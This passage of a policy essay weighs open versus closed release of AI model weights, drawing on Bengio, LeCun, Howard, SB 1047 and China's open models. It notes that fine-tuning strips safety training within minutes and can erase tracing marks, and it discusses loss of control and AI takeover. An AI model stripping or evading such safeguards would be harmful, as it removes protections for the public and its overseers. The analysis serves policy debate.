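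Researchers have also tried to train models so that their safeguards survive fine-tuning. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so at present these methods mostly delay attackers only briefly.

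Tracing cannot prevent misuse, but it could help investigators find out which model an attacker used. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights or behaviour, but fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make current marks undetectable.

Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the model, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Developers may have done more than they reported, but the reports gave readers almost no basis for deciding whether to trust these models. Casper and colleagues nevertheless expect a good future to include a balance of open and closed models, a view Bengio also put his name to.

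### Between open and closed

A developer who is unsure about a model has several choices besides publishing it and locking it away.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored online service | Use the model, within the developer's rules | They cannot inspect or run it themselves |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's computers | Harmful training data can be hard to detect |
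| Weights for vetted users | Run and alter the model privately | One leak makes it public |
| Split model | Run part of it at home and the rest on a server | It is slow, and attackers may reconstruct the hidden part |
| Open release after filtering | Download a model that never learned dangerous material | Users can supply the missing knowledge |

In a staged release, a developer moves from more restricted forms of release to more open ones, watching for trouble. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that some weights might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes. The precedent is poor, because the weights of the first LLaMA leaked. Vetting works better when users get access to a service, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, because the developer can still switch the service off.

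The idea of looking for substitutes goes back to the year of the Senate hearing. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some near-future models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness if developers had to withhold the weights.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, set out an approach that starts from openness as the goal in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company calls safe open models public goods, but it rejects releasing weights indiscriminately and cites the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview as a reason for care. It asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for instance whether defenders have had time to repair their systems. It then picks the most open form of access that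 the evidence supports. A model that is too risky today could therefore become safe to release later without changing, which a fixed capability threshold would not allow.

Thinking Machines applied the policy to its own model, Inkling, using internal tests, four outside organisations and a study that fine-tuned the model to bring out the worst it could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This was a serious effort by the standards of the field, and the company conceded that a model's failure to advance the dangerous frontier did not justify release on its own. But the company was judging its own product, and its conclusion still rested on a comparison with models already in circulation, which lets small risks accumulate from one release to the next.

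### American policy since 2024

The US government considered restricting open weights while Biden was president. His executive order asked for advice on them, and in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, recommended no restrictions for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act.

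Bengio took much the same view as the NTIA of the models available at the time, but they disagreed about who had to prove what. The NTIA would not restrict a model until the government had evidence that it was dangerous. Bengio wanted the developer of a sufficiently powerful model to have evidence that it was safe before releasing its weights.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that the United States had voluntary guidelines on AI risk but no enforceable framework for open weights. The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July, encouraged American companies to release open models, partly for their geostrategic value. Government testers still examine such models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 in 2026, so some of the monitoring has survived.

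### Whether the advice of 2023 came too early

The advice to keep weights open made sense for the models of 2023. Llama 2 was far below the compute threshold in the executive order that Bengio praised that December, and he had already written that AI was not yet competent enough to cause a catastrophe. Open models have since been useful to safety researchers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 in 2025 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and much of the work on tamper resistance requires weights that researchers can modify.

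The best argument on the other side is that smaller harms had already begun. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. That is a strong reason to restrict certain image models or to keep such material out of their training data. It does little to support the halt to large language models that Bengio had recommended when a senator asked him about elections.

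His written proposal for a threshold was better timed. Legislators and testers need years to agree on where to set a threshold and how to measure it, and the rule has to be in place before the first model crosses that threshold. For hacking, they had about three years before the release of GLM-5.3.

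## Who should decide, and the danger of concentrated power

Someone has to enforce a capability threshold. If enforcement works, a few companies or governments will hold the most powerful models and set the terms on which everyone else uses them. Many open-source advocates fear this more than misuse, and the more powerful people expect AI to be, the more it worries them.

### The case against a few gatekeepers

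LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the objection to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after Bengio's hearing. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told the senators it was better to develop AI openly than "behind closed doors by a handful of companies". He expected access to the best AI to become an important source of opportunity for people, companies and economies, most of which could never build such models themselves. He also argued that outsiders who could test a shared model would find its flaws and help fix them. But he conceded that not every model can or should be open.

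LeCun was blunter on social media. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he told the physicist Max Tegmark that he, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to companies lobbying for a ban on open AI research. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or bending regulation to their industry's advantage. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he thought Bengio's side would also call a catastrophe. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta's strategy depended on open models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found another company.

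Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free teaching project fast.ai, had made the argument in more detail that July. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm, so a law that demands safe models leaves the public with a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power will try to get a full model too, by spending about $100 million to train one, or by bribery, blackmail or theft. He also warned that the licensing board that decides who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

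Howard argued that if AI progress stalls, licensing will be unnecessary but tolerable, whereas if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could destroy society. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Bengio's premise that AI may become extremely dangerous, but reached the opposite conclusion.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead. People who cause harm would be liable for it, companies would disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure equipment such as DNA printers. Liability deters a company with assets to lose much better than it deters a terrorist who expects to die or a hacker nobody can identify. Howard also thought there was time to wait and learn, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Three years of progress have made that figure very hard to defend.

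In October 2023 Mozilla gathered more than 1,800 signatures for its short *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The letter grants that people can abuse open models, but it says the same of closed ones and calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". It says it is naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control can protect against large-scale harm. LeCun signed, as did Irina Rish and Blake Richards of Mila, Bengio's own institute. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so the letter isn't a demand to publish everything. A later Mozilla Foundation petition, *Add Your Name*, also leaves room for limits, asking for openness "with safeguards to prevent misuse".

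Publishing weights may not spread power as widely as these critics hope. A student can run one copy of a downloaded model on a rented computer, while a company with a data centre can run thousands at once. The supply of free models also depends on developers, who can stop publishing them at any time. Still, nobody can take a model away from a university or a small country that already has the weights, which matters a good deal if the alternative is a service that a foreign company can switch off.

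### What Bengio concedes

Bengio had made many of the same points himself. In his *Journal of Democracy* essay, published the same month as LeCun's testimony, he wrote that some proposals for regulating AI could harm democracy by concentrating power. His examples were licensing and restrictions on the open distribution of very powerful systems, both of which he had recommended to the Senate in July. If only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, he wrote, the people who control those laboratories may have far too much power.

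That December, he told the Senate forum that the danger would be greatest if a single closed AI were well ahead of all others, because an authoritarian takeover, a leak or a loss of control could then leave everyone else defenceless. In an interview from autumn 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he described the worst outcome as an authoritarian world government that uses AI to watch everyone and never falls.

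Bengio also sees the danger of concentrated power, so LeCun was wrong if he thought Bengio had overlooked it. They disagree about the remedy. LeCun and Howard would spread the technology, while Bengio would restrict it to a few people under democratic control. His plan depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

### Licences and a regulator

In his written testimony of July 2023, Bengio compared access to powerful AI with flying a passenger jet or holding a security clearance, which societies allow only people with the right skills and character to do. He wanted a substantial fraction of the licences for models above the threshold to go to organisations with public funding or a duty to serve the global public good, so that a few corporations would not hold them all.

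A licence could let a university study a frontier model that it can't afford to train itself. But each additional licensee makes a leak like LLaMA's more likely. A public-good mission is also a weak guarantee. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and would presumably have qualified for a licence. Howard had predicted that well-meaning organisations would turn into ordinary profit-seeking companies.

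Bengio wanted a regulator, not a chief executive, to decide whether to release a model's weights, and the usual practice shows why. Özcan and colleagues describe a developer that judged its open model safe under its internal rules, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

A regulator can fall under industry influence too. It has to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would oversee. Bengio would require developers to show that their models are safe, which helps because the agency doesn't have to find every fault itself. But large companies can best afford to assemble evidence of safety, so the rule could protect them from smaller rivals. The agency would also answer to a government with its own aims, such as the Trump administration's geostrategic interest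 in open models.

### Public laboratories in several democracies

*Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* sets out Bengio's most ambitious remedy, a plan B in case regulation failed. Several democracies would fund independent nonprofit laboratories to build safe AI that could defend people against rogue AI. The rules would forbid the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their results with one another, and an umbrella organisation linked to a body such as the United Nations would set common safety standards.

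Bengio defended the design by arguing that companies would keep important discoveries from their competitors and give up some safety for market share. A single government, he argued, might use its laboratory against foreign rivals or its own opponents. He also argued that if one democracy collapsed or accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of similar strength.

Having several laboratories makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI or falling into the wrong hands. If these failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.05^5, about one in three million. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory. The network is therefore safer only if the remaining AIs can contain the one that goes wrong.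 Bengio's own example of a secretly developed biological weapon gives reason to doubt that they can. The failures would not be independent either, because a flaw in a method the laboratories share would affect all of them.

No such network of laboratories exists. Bengio told Obsolete that publicly funded laboratories would not happen in the short term, although he thought governments might change their minds once they saw how much power was in private hands. Public institutions can train large models, as Swiss universities did with the open model Apertus in 2025, but Apertus was well behind the frontier. Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he wants such a system to make honest predictions and to veto an AI agent's action if it would probably cause harm. LawZero has a similar purpose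 to the laboratories he proposed, but it is one organisation and lacks the multilateral oversight he thought essential.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the closest these ideas came to becoming law in the United States in 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

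The bill allowed developers to publish a model's weights unless the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those that others had downloaded. But the duty of care extended to copies that other people had altered with a modest amount of fine-tuning, so developers had to consider what others could turn a model into before releasing it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count, which built part of the marginal-risk argument into the bill.

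In a letter supporting the bill, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They pointed out that it was mild, since it set up no licensing system and relied on companies to assess their own risks. It was much weaker than what Bengio had asked for, because developers, rather than a regulator, would still have decided whether to release a model. The bill did include a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would have been a small step towards the publicly funded AI he wanted.

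Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet dataset, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She expected companies to share less as a result, hurting the universities and small firms that build on open models. The limit on the shutdown rule addressed part of her complaint, but the bill kept the duty of care for altered copies, and a cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing. Li also ran a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

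*Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill* (2024), an anonymous and openly partisan post, lists Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents and criticises Mozilla for joining them on 29 August. That list doesn't fit well with LeCun's theory of regulatory capture. He had accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying to shut out open models, yet OpenAI and Google opposed a bill that would have restricted open models. Anthropic, the third company he had in mind, said after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Big companies may still want a law that suits them better, but most of them wanted no law of this kind.

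Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. The first objection looked stronger in December, when DeepSeek released V3. The model used about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. The bill allowed the state to revise the computing threshold from 2027, but a model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so a cheap and dangerous one would still have been exempt.

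In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves developers to decide whether to release their models' weights.

### If China releases anyway

A law in California or Washington can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. When Obsolete raised this with Bengio in 2023, he called it a "false argument" against regulation, because a country can protect its public from companies within its borders and prepare defences against everyone else. His answer was fair when American companies published most of the leading open models, but Scott Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that China now produces the best ones. If an American law had banned open release in autumn 2026, criminals could still have downloaded GLM-5.3, and honest users would have lost the American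 alternatives.

Such a law would do more good for models more capable than the open ones Chinese developers have already released. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If American companies published their strongest models, everyone would immediately have access to that more advanced technology, including Chinese developers, who could build on it. By holding those models back, American companies can therefore give defenders some time.

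Bengio wanted to give other countries a reason to hold back. He suggested to Obsolete that countries with common safety standards should trade freely and put up barriers to AI products from countries outside the group. This might work on companies that sell AI services, but it would do little about released weights, since nobody can put a tariff on a free download. An importing country could ban its businesses from using such models, but criminals would ignore the ban.

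That leaves an agreement with China. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio called talks with Beijing the "immediate and primary action", with other countries joining once the US and China had agreed on principles. In slides from 2025, he compared the treaties he wanted to past efforts to avert nuclear catastrophe, and said the treaties would need technology to verify compliance. A ban on open release would be unusually easy to check, because a company can't publish a model in secret. It would be harder to prove that a government had arranged an anonymous leak. China would also have to give up the influence it gains when people around the world build on its models. In return, it would get protection from attacks that could hit Chinese banks and hospitals as easily as American ones.

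### Bengio on Mythos

In January 2026 Bengio still described dangerous open models as a future problem. At the World Economic Forum in Davos he debated them with Eric Xing, a computer scientist who builds open models. According to Digital Watch, everyone on the panel supported open source for current systems. Bengio thought open source might become dangerous once someone could turn the models into weapons, while Xing trusted competition, shared knowledge and human oversight to keep the risks manageable.

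Three months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from everyone except its chosen partners. Bengio had asked for this kind of restraint, but he objected to who had exercised it. *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". The first companies to get the model were all American. The Bank of England had to press Anthropic for access on behalf of British banks, while other regulators complained that they could not assess the danger.

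Howard had predicted much of this in 2023. A single company held a tool that the rest of the world needed to defend itself, and governments had to ask for it. Bengio accepted the complaint but still rejected open release. He told Nolan that an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration should oversee such decisions, under international commitments that included China. He estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, which did not reassure him. He warned that open models could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after the interview.

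He also warned that an AI can now search the code of ordinary open-source software for weaknesses far faster than people can. Programmers have long thought such software safer because many people can inspect the code. He still credited open systems with important benefits for transparency and democracy.

### Chaos, domination and takeover

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) considers open and closed models in light of three dangers: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Withholding weights makes chaos less likely but concentrated power more likely, and publishing them does the reverse. He proposes managing the technology as a global public good. Thinking Machines uses nearly the same words to argue for publishing safe models, but Bengio means that AI should serve everyone,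 not that everyone should have a copy.

The effect on loss of control is less clear. Bengio expects open release to increase the risk. Some people whose greatest fear is an AI takeover disagree, at least about models somewhat more capable than today's. They argue that open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how models go wrong, and let the public see what AI can do while there is still time to react.

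A calculation with invented numbers shows how this argument can hold even if open models cause deaths. Suppose that publishing a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. That is an expected 30,000 deaths a year. If the resulting research and public awareness also lower the chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, the expected benefit is 800,000 lives. But if publication raises the risk of takeover by the same amount, the result reverses, and nobody can measure effects that small. Researchers can also learn a lot from smaller open models. If companies gave outside researchers enough access to their closed models, much of the remaining benefit of publishing powerful ones would disappear.

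Alexander also cautiously accepts open weights, but for a different reason. He worries about superintelligent AI but doesn't want to put political effort into a ban, because he expects governments to impose one after the first serious attacks. He thinks hacking will provide enough warning, and that AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly. He admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI is advancing quickly, so there may be no small attack before a much deadlier one. Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that the world should not wait for such a crisis. Even if a warning does come, a ban would stop only future releases.
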